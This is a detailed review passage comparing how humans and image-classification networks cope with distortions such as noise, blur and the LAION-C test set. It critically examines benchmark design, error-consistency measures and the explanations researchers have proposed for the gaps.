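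Yin and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks on 12 distortions and tested them on a thirteenth, much like the 2018 experiment with eight image types. When they left out impulse noise, accuracy on it was 90.2%, compared with 54.3% for a standard network. The training included two other kinds of pixel noise, which evidently helped, whereas in 2018 training on salt-and-pepper noise hardly helped with uniform noise. The noises in both experiments have broad spectra, so frequency can't explain the different outcomes.

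## New distortions for models trained on web images

Yin and colleagues controlled every training image, so they could test a network on a distortion it had never trained on. Nobody has that control over the training images of models that learn from hundreds of millions of web pictures, so these models' good scores on ImageNet-C may reflect only exposure to blur, noise and compression during training. Li and colleagues therefore built LAION-C, a test set of six distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web.

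### Do web pictures explain the good scores?

LAION contains noisy and blurred pictures, so models trained on it could have learned from them, but this doesn't show how much they did. A better test is to remove those pictures and retrain the models. Researchers have run this test with drawings and paintings instead, and their results at first seem to conflict.

In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained CLIP on about 200 million pictures from LAION and ImageNet. They then retrained it without the 8.3 million pictures that resembled a test set of sketches more closely than anything in ImageNet did. Accuracy on the sketches fell only from 50.2% to 44.8%. They estimated that a network trained on ImageNet alone, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would get about 14%. Close matches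 to the test pictures therefore explain little of CLIP's success.

However, at least 11 million other drawings and paintings remained in the training set, according to Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024). They trained CLIP on 57 million LAION pictures that a classifier had identified as photographs. This model got 17.8% of drawings, paintings and similar pictures right, while a model trained on a random LAION sample of the same size got 39.6% right. The model trained on photographs did slightly better on photographs. CLIP evidently needed some drawings in its training to recognize such pictures well, even if those drawings didn't closely match the test pictures.

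Exposure may also explain good scores on blur and noise, but neither experiment removed blurred or noisy photographs, so this idea still rests on an analogy with drawings. Removing them would be difficult, because so many photographs have something out of focus.

Training on web images has not made noise easy for models, either. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports that one version of CLIP classified only 37.9% of CIFAR-10's small images correctly under the strongest Gaussian noise, compared with 10% for random guessing. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly reduced CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C from the third of five severity levels upward. The models that Li and colleagues tested averaged around 60% or more on ImageNet-C, but a model can reach such an average while still doing poorly on some distortions.

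### Six artificial distortions

LAION-C uses 4,368 photographs from ImageNet's validation set, 273 for each of 16 categories. Li and colleagues removed photographs that showed objects from two categories, then applied every distortion at five levels, which gave 131,040 test pictures, each 224 pixels wide.

| Distortion | What happens to the picture | Mildest level | Strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|
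| Mosaic | Small pictures of similar average colour replace square tiles | Tiles 4 pixels wide | Tiles 28 pixels wide |
| Glitched | Regions slide sideways and the colour layers separate | 4 regions, moved by 8% of the width | 20 regions, moved by 200% |
| Vertical lines | Short coloured lines, tilted to follow nearby edges, replace the picture | 224 columns, 1-pixel steps | 60 columns, 8-pixel steps |
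| Geometric shapes | Squares, circles and stars cover the picture | 150 shapes | 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Patches of other photographs, 16 pixels wide, cover the picture | 100 patches | 1,200 patches |
| Luminance checkerboard | Squares in a 14 by 14 grid become lighter or darker | By 50 on the 0-to-255 scale | By 150 to 255 |

Li and colleagues describe the mosaic numbers both as tile sizes and as the number of tiles along each side. Only tile size makes sense, because 4 is the easiest level and a picture made of 4 by 4 tiles would be the hardest. At the strongest level, the picture has 64 tiles.

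The distortions target different weaknesses. Mosaics and stickers add misleading detail, so an observer has to judge the picture as a whole. The glitches and vertical lines destroy texture. The shapes test whether an observer can mentally complete a partly hidden object, which even infants can do. The checkerboard tests whether they can adjust to local changes in brightness.

### How unfamiliar are they?

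Li and colleagues offer a search, a comparison of difficulty and a measured distance as evidence that their distortions are rarer in web data than those of ImageNet-C.

The search easily turned up examples of the ImageNet-C distortions in LAION, but Li and colleagues don't report a similar search for their own six distortions. Photo mosaics, collages and glitch art are all popular online, and the code for the glitched pictures was inspired by a public program for making such effects. LAION-C makes the glitches much stronger, but its milder levels may not be new to a model trained on web images.

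Models lost much more accuracy on LAION-C than on a version of ImageNet-C with the same 16 categories. This is weak evidence that LAION-C's distortions were unfamiliar to the models, because Li and colleagues chose distortions that challenged models and set the strongest level so that either people or a medium-sized vision transformer fell to chance. A distortion can also be common on the web and still be hard, as Gaussian noise is for CLIP. If difficulty did indicate unfamiliarity, the luminance checkerboard would hardly count as unfamiliar, since one model classified 98.6% of those pictures correctly.

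For the distance, they used a CLIP model to turn every picture into a list of feature values and compared the collections with a measure called the Fréchet inception distance (FID). With a single feature that has means $m_1$ and $m_2$ and standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ in two collections, the distance is

$$(m_1-m_2)^2+(s_1-s_2)^2.$$

For a single image feature, the distance between two datasets is the squared difference between their means plus the squared difference between their standard deviations. If the means are 2 and 5 and the standard deviations are 1 and 3, the distance is 9 + 4 = 13. The full measure covers all features at once and also compares how they vary together. The distance from LAION was about 70 for LAION-C and about 40 for ImageNet-C.

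This is the best of the three, but the distance doesn't depend only on how rare the distortions are. Some of it may come from the choice of photographs, and Li and colleagues don't report the distance for the undistorted versions. Very strong distortions would also increase the distance, even if milder versions were common on the web. And because FID compares whole collections, a large distance doesn't rule out a small share of similar images, which Mintun and colleagues found can be enough for a network to learn from. These distortions are therefore likely to be rarer in LAION than blur or noise, but the models may still have trained on something like them.

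Models that score well on ImageNet-C also tend to score well on LAION-C, which would be unexpected if exposure to similar distortions in training were the main reason for good ImageNet-C scores. Among 40 models with at least 60% accuracy on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests (Kendall's tau) was 0.66, which means that about 83% of all pairs of models came out in the same order on both. Li and colleagues emphasize the pairs that changed places, but the agreement suggests that ImageNet-C still measures something general. This could simply be because larger and better-trained models do better on both tests.

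### Nineteen students and 58 models

The human participants were 20 university students, one of whom Li and colleagues excluded for extreme tiredness. The other 19 each classified 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, compared with 200 milliseconds in the Tübingen experiments, so too little viewing time probably doesn't explain their errors.

Each person saw only two of the distortions, with 300 pictures of each, so about six people saw each distortion. They practised on other distortions beforehand. They earned 12 euros an hour, plus a small bonus for each block of 60 pictures in which they got more than 90% correct. The bonus may not have motivated them much, since even on the glitched pictures, the easiest distortion for people, the best person averaged 78.7%.

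The 58 models ranged from older convolutional networks to large vision transformers trained on web images. Li and colleagues publish full scores for 16 of these and for two general-purpose AI models that accept pictures, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. These are average accuracies over the five levels, in percent. The best person and the best model can differ from row to row, and the ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet:

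| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 28.0 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 | 18.8 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 | 20.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 | 23.4 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 | 21.2 |
| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 | 7.0 |

The best models beat the best people by 18 points on stickers, 35 on the checkerboard and 41 on shapes. They were about level on the other three distortions, where the largest gap was the best person's 4.4-point lead on mosaics. That is within the margin of error for one person's 300 answers, which is nearly 6 points. At the strongest level of vertical lines, people beat every model.

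Comparing the best person with the best model exaggerates how well both groups do. If six people were equally good, luck alone would put the highest score about 4 points above their average. The highest score was actually 6 to 12 points above the average, so some people probably were better than others. The best model comes from a much larger and more varied group, and it isn't always the same model.

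But the main result doesn't depend on this choice. A single model, the largest version of a vision transformer called EVA, averaged 67.5% over all six distortions, while the average person scored 47.0%. Averaging the best person's score on each distortion gives 55.2%, though no individual achieved this because nobody saw all six. Of the 18 models with full scores, nine beat the average person and four beat this combined score. The largest EVA did about as well as the average person on mosaics and glitched pictures, and clearly better on the other four distortions.

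A few large models match or exceed people, but neural networks in general do not. The ResNet-50 averaged 19.9% and scored below the average person on every distortion, by 50 points on the glitched pictures. If Li and colleagues had tested only the kind of network used in 2018, people would still have scored much higher. All the models tested date from 2024 or earlier. Nobody seems to have published LAION-C scores for their 2026 successors, which would probably be higher.

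The choice of distortion levels doesn't seem to have favoured the models. Where a vision transformer's failure determined the strongest level, the test included pictures certain to be hard for at least one model. But the choice makes the averages arbitrary, because using more mild levels or fewer strong ones would change every number in the table, and perhaps the size of the gaps.

### Practice at filling in hidden parts

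Some models may have scored high on stickers partly because of how they were trained. EVA and BEiT-V2 learned partly by masked image modelling, in which the training program hides patches of a picture and the network predicts what is missing. The two EVA and two BEiT-V2 models have the four highest sticker scores of the 16 image classifiers, from 34.6% to 53.4%, and the next best scored 24.6%. If this training is the cause, these models had already trained on a somewhat similar task, even though pictures with stickers were new to them.

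The same explanation fails for geometric shapes. The EVA models scored highest on those, at 76.4% and 81.0%, while the BEiT-V2 models scored lowest, below 12%. Both distortions hide most of the object, so it is surprising that the same network can score so differently on them. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully explored why some models fail on particular distortions.

For the luminance checkerboard, they suggest that vision transformers benefit from processing a picture in patches. The checkerboard's squares are 16 pixels wide, the same as the patches of some transformers, so each patch would get a uniform change in brightness. But the transformers with that patch size scored 68% to 71%, while the three best used 14-pixel patches, which don't line up with the squares. ConvNeXt-XXL, a large convolutional network trained on web images, scored 77.4%. Model size and training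 data seem to matter more here than the patches.

### How much information is left

To check whether the distorted pictures were still recognizable at all, Li and colleagues fine-tuned one large model on the distortions themselves. It was ViT-H, a vision transformer trained on two billion LAION pictures and then on ImageNet. They used more than 336,000 pictures from ImageNet's training set, distorted in the same six ways:

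| Test pictures | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2% | 80.6% |
| Vertical lines | 51.2% | 93.6% |
| Glitched | 69.8% | 96.8% |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2% | 97.8% |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4% | 89.8% |
| Stickers | 24.6% | 67.4% |
| Undistorted | 99.8% | 99.2% |

Most of the pictures contain enough information to identify the object. Fine-tuning improved accuracy most at the strongest levels. On the strongest vertical lines, where people had beaten every model, accuracy rose from 19.4% to 90.0%. On the strongest mosaics it rose from 14.7% to 47.7%, so even 64 tiles of roughly the right colours are often enough. The fine-tuned model also did far better than the best person on all six distortions, much as the 2018 networks had beaten people on the distortions they trained on.

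The fine-tuned scores are a lower bound on the best possible score, since a better model or longer training might raise them. Li and colleagues call them an upper bound for models without fine-tuning, but a different vision transformer had already scored slightly higher on the checkerboard, at 98.6%, without any fine-tuning.

ViT-H was trained on all six distortions together, so the experiment doesn't show whether learning one helps with another. The 2018 experiments left one distortion out of training, and the same could be done here by fine-tuning on five and testing on the sixth. Stickers and shapes would be a particularly interesting pair, because both cover the object but BEiT-V2 handled them very differently. Such a test on LAION-C might show whether learning transfers between distortions, a question studied since 2017, in a model with much broader initial training than a ResNet-50.

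### Backgrounds

A model can name the right object without recognizing the object itself. For example, a few visible patches of open water make "boat" or "fish" a good guess. Li and colleagues think models probably use such background cues when stickers hide nearly everything else.

By their estimate, the stickers cover 66% of the object at the mildest level and 92% at the strongest. Random placement should cover even more at the strongest level, because the chance that a given pixel escapes all 1,200 stickers is about

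$$\left(1-\frac{16^2}{224^2}\right)^{1200}\approx 0.002.$$

So little of the object or background is visible that the models' advantage on stickers probably comes mostly from the weaker levels. By the same formula, the 400 stickers at the middle level leave about 13% of the picture uncovered. A model might combine these scattered pieces better than a person can.

Li and colleagues infer from the pictures and scores that the models use backgrounds, but they don't test this directly. A direct test could remove the objects and check whether the models still give the right answers, or paste the objects onto misleading backgrounds. Using backgrounds wouldn't make the models' answers illegitimate, since people use context too. But it would matter for a claim about object recognition, because a model that relies on water to find boats will do worse on a boat in a car park. Backgrounds can't easily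 explain the models' lead on the checkerboard, where nothing is covered and people see the same background.

GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro made a different kind of mistake with stickers. GPT-4o's wrong answers usually named something shown on the stickers, and Gemini's were similar. For one mosaic of a fruit, GPT-4o answered "butterfly" and explained that many of the small pictures contained butterflies. A model's explanation is not reliable evidence of how it reached its answer, but this one fits the error. The two models averaged 54.1% and 50.2% over all six distortions, close to people and well below EVA.

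### Do the models fail on the same pictures as people?

Error consistency between models and people on LAION-C ranged from about 0 to 0.4. Li and colleagues conclude that the models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like, and that they succeed with "super-human strategies". The accuracy results suggest different strategies, especially on the checkerboard and the shapes, but the error consistency is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

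Each test picture received only one human answer, so agreement between people can't be calculated, and 0.4 could be close to the ceiling or far below it. On the older Tübingen pictures, Xu and colleagues found that agreement between people varied with the distortion and dropped sharply once recognition fell to chance. They recommend leaving out such conditions, but LAION-C includes them by design.

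Differences in accuracy also limit the possible values of error consistency. On the checkerboard, the largest EVA scored 97.2% and the average person 53.1%. With those accuracies, error consistency can't exceed about 0.06, even if all of EVA's few errors fall on pictures that people also get wrong.

Combining easy and hard levels has the opposite effect and raises error consistency. Suppose a person and a model are each right on 90% of mild pictures and 10% of strong ones, and their errors within each level are unrelated. They agree on 82% of pictures at both levels. With equal numbers of mild and strong pictures, each has an overall accuracy of 50%, so the expected agreement is 50% and error consistency is (0.82 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.64. That would look like strong agreement, but it arises only because both do worse on strong distortions. Li and colleagues seem to have calculated one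 figure per model from all the human answers, so some of the reported consistency may arise this way.

Klein and colleagues, two of whom also worked on LAION-C, point out that LAION-C reports error consistency without confidence intervals. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer. LAION-C has about 1,900 human answers for each distortion, which is enough to calculate intervals, but comparing people with each other would require new participants to classify the same pictures.

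Li and colleagues also argue that better performance now indicates less human-like vision. Results on the Tübingen pictures don't support this as a general rule. Xu and colleagues used these pictures to compare convolutional networks, vision transformers and models trained on both pictures and text, including CLIP. The models trained on pictures and text made the most consistently human-like errors across moderate and strong distortions, although none matched people's errors nearly as closely as people match each other's.

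## Which distortions separate people from networks most

Blur and noise levels have no common scale, so choosing stronger blur or weaker noise could change which of the two seems to separate people from networks more. Xu and colleagues therefore built a scale based on how hard people find each level, using the human data from Geirhos and colleagues' 2021 study.

### A scale based on human accuracy

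The scale first converts each accuracy $a$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$, which spreads out values close to 0% or 100%. For each condition, meaning one distortion at one level, Xu and colleagues then calculated an effect size called Glass's delta:

$$\Delta=\frac{\bar l_d-\bar l_u}{s_u}$$

Here $\bar l_d$ is people's average logit on the distorted pictures, $\bar l_u$ is their average on undistorted ones, and $s_u$ is the standard deviation of the undistorted scores. The undistorted average was 2.14, or about 89% correct, with a standard deviation of 0.28. If people get 75% of a set right, the logit is 1.10 and delta is (1.10 − 2.14) / 0.28, or about −3.7. At 50% correct, delta is about −7.6.

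Xu and colleagues scored 65 distorted conditions this way, with four participants in each. A statistical model that fits several bell curves to the scores worked best with four groups, which they call reference, near, far and extreme. The reference range holds undistorted pictures and distortions that barely affect people's accuracy. Accuracy falls moderately in the near range, much more in the far range, and to chance level in the extreme range. The far range is the least clearly defined, probably because few conditions fall into it.

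On this scale, a blur of 5 pixels is about as hard as high-pass filtering at 1 pixel or a fully coherent eidolon with a reach of 8. The resulting images look nothing alike, and no one could tell from the settings alone that they are about equally hard.

In the 2018 Tübingen experiments, people got roughly half of the pictures right at several distortion levels. The table compares people with the standard ResNet-50 trained from scratch on the 16 categories. The deltas are approximate because they combine average scores from 2018 with the undistorted baseline from 2021.

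| Distortion | People | Delta | Standard ResNet-50 | Human lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise, width 0.35 | 45.6% | −8.3 | 6.2% | 39 |
| Contrast of 5% | 47.6% | −8.0 | 13.1% | 35 |
| Phase noise, 90 degrees | 57.4% | −6.6 | 23.3% | 34 |
| Blur, 7 pixels | 49.8% | −7.7 | 21.1% | 29 |

Noise separates this network from people most, and the true difference may be larger than measured, since the network's accuracy was already at chance and couldn't fall further. Matching the difficulty removes one arbitrary choice from the ranking, but the order still depends on which network is tested. The pretrained networks of 2018 were only slightly worse than people on contrast and phase noise, and much worse on blur.

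### What the best models had mastered by 2021

Geirhos and colleagues (2021) compared 52 models with 90 people, who completed 85,120 trials. Twelve of the 17 test sets used the distortions from 2018. The other five consisted of sketches, outlines, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and photographs rendered in the style of a painting.

The best models were more accurate than people on 12 of the 17 sets: the repainted photographs and every 2018 distortion except low-pass filtering, which blurs the picture. People were more accurate on blurred pictures, sketches, outlines, silhouettes and cue-conflict images. The blurs compared ranged from 1 to 10 pixels, so people's lead there did not come from pictures that hardly anyone could recognize.

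Not all models had improved this much. A standard ResNet-50 averaged 55.9% accuracy over the 17 sets, compared with about 73% for people. A vision transformer trained on 14 million pictures reached 73.3%. The most accurate model, Noisy Student, reached 82.9%. It is a convolutional network trained on 300 million pictures labeled by another network.

The amount of training data had the clearest effect. A ResNet-50 trained on 940 million web images averaged 67.7% accuracy, almost 12 points more than the standard ResNet-50. In a regression across all 52 models, larger datasets were associated with higher accuracy, while vision transformers had no overall advantage over convolutional networks.

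The alterations made to pictures during training also affected which distortions a model could handle. Among models trained without labels, those trained with SimCLR did best on uniform noise, low contrast and high-pass filtering. SimCLR crops pictures, changes their colours and blurs them. Networks trained with labels and the same alterations did equally well, so the alterations explain the gain. This is another case where training with blur, combined here with other alterations, improved accuracy on noise.

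Adversarial training had the opposite effect. The more strongly a network had been trained against attacks, the worse it did on ordinary distortions. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut these networks' accuracy by 50%.

### Covering the whole range of distortion

Testing a distortion at only a few fixed levels can miss the levels at which people and networks differ. In *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance*, Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) instead drew random levels of 14 distortions. They collected about 70,000 answers on distorted pictures from 7,718 people recruited through Mechanical Turk. The task used the 16 Tübingen categories, a 200-millisecond viewing time and a noise mask. They compared these people with 21 models, including DINOv2, a large vision transformer trained without labels.

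The scale is based on a formula called visual information fidelity, which estimates how much of the information a viewer could get from the original picture survives in the distorted one. Subtracting the fidelity from 1 gives the visual change, which runs from 0 for no loss to 1 for complete loss. By this measure, the five levels of motion blur in ImageNet-C cover only a third of the range, and its Gaussian noise includes almost no mild cases.

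The formula doesn't require human answers, but equal visual change doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. Human accuracy started to drop at different points on its scale for different distortions, so the scale is less suitable than Xu and colleagues' for ranking them. The formula also can't handle rotation, because it compares the two pictures location by location.

To compare a model with people, Shen and colleagues plotted accuracy against visual change and calculated how much of the area under the human curve the model's curve also covers:

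$$\text{index}=1-\frac{A_{h>m}}{A_h}$$

$A_h$ is the area under the human curve, and $A_{h>m}$ is the area where the human curve lies above the model's. If $A_h$ is 0.80 and $A_{h>m}$ is 0.20, the index is 0.75. An index of 1 requires the model to at least match people at every level of distortion. A model that is slightly less accurate than people on mild distortions and much more accurate on strong ones would have a higher average accuracy than people but an index below 1.

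No model reached 1 for Gaussian or uniform noise. The three best models did better than people on Gaussian noise only where the visual change exceeded 0.85. Shen and colleagues found the largest remaining gaps on blur, which agrees with the 2021 result for low-pass filtering.

The detailed published results cover three distortions. The figures are average accuracies over the whole range, in percent. The human figures are calculated from the networks' accuracies and the networks' published scores relative to people. Median blur replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood.

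| Distortion | People | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 fine-tuned on distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median blur | 84 | 53 | 69 |
| Glass blur | 82 | 47 | 65 |
| Frost | 81 | 43 | 58 |

As a group, the models trailed people most on blur, but this wasn't true of every network. The standard ResNet-50 trailed people by more on frost than on either kind of blur. Fine-tuning it on only about 12,000 photographs closed roughly half of each gap, but it still trailed people by 15 points or more.

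The two studies' results for uniform noise seem to conflict. The best models in the 2021 study beat people, but no model in the 2024 study matched people at every noise level. That requirement could explain the difference by itself. The studies also used different models, and Shen and colleagues did not include Noisy Student. The Tübingen noise pictures were also faint and grey, so the two tests differed in more than their noise levels.

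Shen and colleagues also provide some of the human data missing from the 2018 experiments on noise. At equal visual change, people did about equally well with uniform, Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, based on overlapping confidence intervals, which could hide small differences. Impulse noise resembles salt-and-pepper noise, so this result supports the assumption that people find uniform and salt-and-pepper noise about equally hard. Models also did about equally well with uniform and Gaussian noise up to a visual change of 0.8, but did better with uniform noise beyond that.

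### Difficulty and the errors people make

Two distortions that lower accuracy equally can still cause different mistakes, so Xu and colleagues compared how people's wrong answers were spread over the categories for every pair of conditions. Errors were more similar between conditions in the same difficulty range than between conditions in different ranges (effect size 0.60). Sharing a distortion type made much less difference (effect size 0.16). People's mistakes on slightly blurred pictures therefore tend to resemble their mistakes on slightly noisy pictures more than those on heavily blurred ones.

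Xu and colleagues acknowledge that some of this similarity may be accidental, because people make few errors in the near range. In the far range, some conditions with the same distortion did group together, so the type of distortion may matter more when the damage is severe.

They also measured how well models agree with people, using error consistency and misclassification agreement. Misclassification agreement is how often two observers give the same wrong answer on pictures they both get wrong, corrected for chance. Overall, no model agreed with people as much as people agreed with each other, but several came close on misclassification agreement in the near range.

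Xu and colleagues found that convolutional networks agreed with people significantly better than vision transformers did in the near range, while transformers did significantly better in the far range. There, the convolutional networks' error consistency with people fell almost to zero on blur and uniform noise. One exception was mild blur, where transformers agreed with people better even in the near range. The transformer group also included EfficientNet, a convolutional network, but one model out of nine probably didn't change the result. The paper's abstract matches these findings, but its introduction states the reverse.

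The ranking may reflect how accurate the networks are as much as which pictures they get wrong, because a difference in accuracy limits error consistency. If people are right on 80% of mildly distorted pictures, a transformer that is right on 95% can't score above about 0.35, while a convolutional network that is also right on 80% has no such limit. Xu and colleagues found that in the near range, transformers often matched or beat other models' accuracy but agreed least with people, which fits this explanation. In the far range, convolutional networks differ most from people in accuracy, for example on blur.

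The same problem complicates a 2021 result from Geirhos and colleagues. On the five test sets where people were more accurate than the best models, they found that more accurate models also made more human-like errors. They found no such improvement on the 12 sets where the best models were more accurate than people. But as a model improves on the five sets, its accuracy gets closer to that of people, which raises the limit on its error consistency. On the other 12, a model that has already passed people moves further from human accuracy as it improves, which lowers the limit. Part of the pattern could therefore arise without any change in how models recognize objects.

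Noisy Student ranked first of the 52 models in accuracy but only eighteenth in overall similarity to people. Wichmann and Geirhos argue more generally that no single ranking can capture how good a model of human vision is.

Klein and colleagues recommend testing models at a difficulty where people get half the pictures right. Error consistency can then be read as the share of human responses the model copied, even if its accuracy differs from people's. Human accuracy of 50% corresponds to a delta of about −7.6 on Xu and colleagues' scale, so using this level for every distortion would also make the distortions equally difficult for people. The limit for very accurate models would remain, however. Because half of the human responses are wrong, a model that gets 95% of the pictures right could have copied at most a tenth of those responses.

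The 95% intervals for error consistency come from redrawing the trials at random, with repeats allowed, recalculating error consistency many times and taking the middle 95% of the results. Each condition in the 2021 data has only 160 to 640 pictures, so its interval is wide, especially when observers are nearly always right or nearly always wrong. An average over all 17 test sets is much more reliable than a comparison between two distortions, such as blur and rotation. The data are therefore better evidence that models and people make different errors than of which distortion makes their errors differ most.

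### Confusions that go one way

Two 2026 studies reanalyzed the errors in the Tübingen data. In *Directional Confusions Reveal Divergent Inductive Biases Through Rate-Distortion Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) tested whether observers confuse two categories equally often in both directions. If an observer labels 10% of cat images as dogs and 4% of dog images as cats, that pair has a one-way confusion of 6 percentage points. The 16 categories form 120 pairs.

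| Observers | Pairs with a one-way confusion | Average size in points |
|---|---|---|
| People | 71% | 4.2 |
| All networks | 54% | 14.1 |
| Networks in the "specialised" group | 50% | 3.0 |
| Networks in the "all-noise" group | 58% | 2.5 |

People have many weak one-way confusions, while networks have fewer but much stronger ones. This extends the earlier finding that standard networks labelled most noisy pictures "bottle" or "dog". The networks' most common wrong answer also varied more across distortions than people's did.

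The "specialised" networks had trained on a single distortion and the "all-noise" networks on a mixture. Training made their one-way confusions as weak as people's or weaker, but the confusions still involved fewer pairs than people's did. This difference in number is less certain because even a tiny imbalance counts as a one-way confusion. An observer who makes more errors or completes more trials will usually show more of them, and these two groups made fewer errors than people. The difference in size is clearer for the standard networks and a third group, called "distortion-trained", which ranged from 12.1 to 15.4 points, while individual participants averaged between 2.4 and 4.3.

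The results for the specialised networks probably cover only the distortion each network had trained on. Caglar and colleagues describe these networks as tested on all distortions, but they report at most 81 combinations of network and condition for the group, and testing all nine networks on everything would give several hundred. Testing each network only on its own distortion would also explain why the group was more accurate than people. If they were tested that way, the group's weak confusions don't show how such networks behave on an unfamiliar distortion.

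In the other reanalysis, *Same Compression Principle, Different Geometry*, Caglar, Mediano and Lin (2026) asked how suddenly recognition breaks down. They estimated how serious each mistake is from each observer's pattern of confusions, then calculated how errors would grow if the observer kept less and less information about the picture. A measure called curvature is low if errors grow steadily and high if they stay rare until some point and then increase sharply.

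Standard convolutional networks had higher curvature than people. The distortion-trained group's curvature was closer to people's, but the group was less accurate than people. The specialised and all-noise groups were more accurate than people, but their curvature was lower, so their errors grew even more steadily than people's. No group matched people on both curvature and accuracy. Of the model families tested, only vision transformers had a curvature that could not be distinguished from people's.

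Caglar and colleagues write that standard networks are more brittle than people even when they are equally accurate. The averages support this only weakly, because the lack of a statistically significant difference doesn't show that accuracy is equal, and people were much more accurate than networks on several distortions in the original experiments. Their regressions, which adjust for accuracy within each condition, are better evidence. Neither reanalysis ranks the distortions by how much people's and networks' errors differ.

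### The distortions compared

In the table below, early networks are those designed from 2012 to 2016 and not deliberately trained on distorted images, although some of the tests took place later. "Large" and "small" describe the Tübingen accuracy curves. Because the tests varied in difficulty, the point differences give the direction and rough size of each gap but not an exact ranking. The last six rows come from LAION-C, and both comparisons in them are with the average person.

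Early networks trailed people on nearly everything except colour changes, and by 30 points or more on noise, eidolons and glitched pictures. People kept their clearest lead over later models on blur. Those models date from 2023 or earlier, so the comparison doesn't show whether the best models of 2026 still trail people on blur. Networks have overtaken people on geometric shapes and the luminance checkerboard, and the gap there is now larger than most of the old gaps.

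| Distortion | Early networks | Later models | Source for early networks | Source for later models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | People ahead by 31 to 56 points at a width of 0.1 | Best models ahead in 2021; none matched people at every level in 2024 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2017 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021; Shen and colleagues, 2024 |
| Gaussian noise | People tolerated 3.4 times as much noise relative to signal | Three best models ahead only under the heaviest noise | Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021 | Shen and colleagues, 2024 |
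| Spatially correlated noise | People tolerated 1.8 times as much noise relative to signal | No comparable data | Jang, McCormack and Tong, 2021 | None |
| Low-pass filtering | People ahead, large gap | People still ahead | Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 |
| Median blur | People ahead by 31 points | People ahead; blur has the largest remaining gaps | Shen and colleagues, 2024 | Shen and colleagues, 2024 |
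| Glass blur | People ahead by 35 points | People ahead; blur has the largest remaining gaps | Shen and colleagues, 2024 | Shen and colleagues, 2024 |
| Frost | People ahead by 38 points | No model matched people at every level | Shen and colleagues, 2024 | Shen and colleagues, 2024 |
| High-pass filtering | People ahead, large gap | Best models ahead | Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 |
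| Rotation | People ahead, large gap | Best models ahead | Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 |
| Eidolons | People ahead by 37 points at a reach of 8 and full coherence | Best models ahead | Geirhos and colleagues, 2017 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 |
| Low contrast | People ahead, small gap | Best models ahead | Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 |
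| Phase noise | People ahead, small gap | Best models ahead | Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 |
| Equalized power spectrum | People ahead, small gap | Best models ahead | Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 |
| Greyscale and opponent colours | Almost no gap | Best models ahead | Geirhos and colleagues, 2018 | Geirhos and colleagues, 2021 |
| Mosaic | People ahead by 23 points | Best model ahead by 3 points | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
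| Vertical lines | People ahead by 25 points | Best model ahead by 15 points | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| Glitched | People ahead by 50 points | Best model ahead by 7 points | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| Luminance checkerboard | People ahead by 30 points | Best model ahead by 46 points | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
| Geometric shapes | People ahead by 13 points | Best model ahead by 47 points | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Li and colleagues, 2025 |
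| Stickers | People ahead by 22 points | Best model ahead by 24 points | Li and colleagues, 2025 | Li and colleagues, 2025 |

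## How the proposed explanations fit the results

Earlier sections examined whether similarity between training and test distortions, or reliance on particular spatial frequencies, could explain the gaps between people and networks. Researchers have also proposed that people have had more practice with distorted images, that networks rely too much on texture, and that the brain has processing steps that networks lack.

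### Past exposure

People have seen fog, blur and dim light all their lives. If that exposure made them robust to distortion, networks with similar exposure should do as well as people, and people with less exposure should do worse.

In 2017 Dodge and Karam objected that the first Tübingen study gave people an "unfair advantage", because people may have seen distorted images before, while the researchers had not fine-tuned their networks on any. The objection is reasonable, since fine-tuning removed much of the gap between people and networks in the second Arizona State study. Geirhos and colleagues replied in 2018 that people had never seen many of the exact distortions in the experiments, such as eidolons and uniform noise.

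This is a good reply to the claim that each distortion needs its own practice, but a weaker one to the claim that experience with fog, rain and dirty windows teaches general robustness. The 2018 networks trained on eight image types also had varied practice, yet they did badly on the noise left out of their training. If people do get general robustness from experience, they must learn in a different way than those networks did.

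Children provide a test of explanations based on exposure, because exposure builds up with age. Huber and colleagues tested 146 children aged 4 to 15, some on salt-and-pepper noise, some on eidolons and some on cue-conflict images. Accuracy rose with age, mostly between the groups aged 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. However, the youngest children also scored lower on undistorted pictures, mainly because they had trouble with certain categories. They recognized 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults, but did nearly as well as adults on airplanes. Relative to their scores on undistorted pictures, the youngest children lost about as much accuracy as adults under noise, and only slightly more with eidolons.

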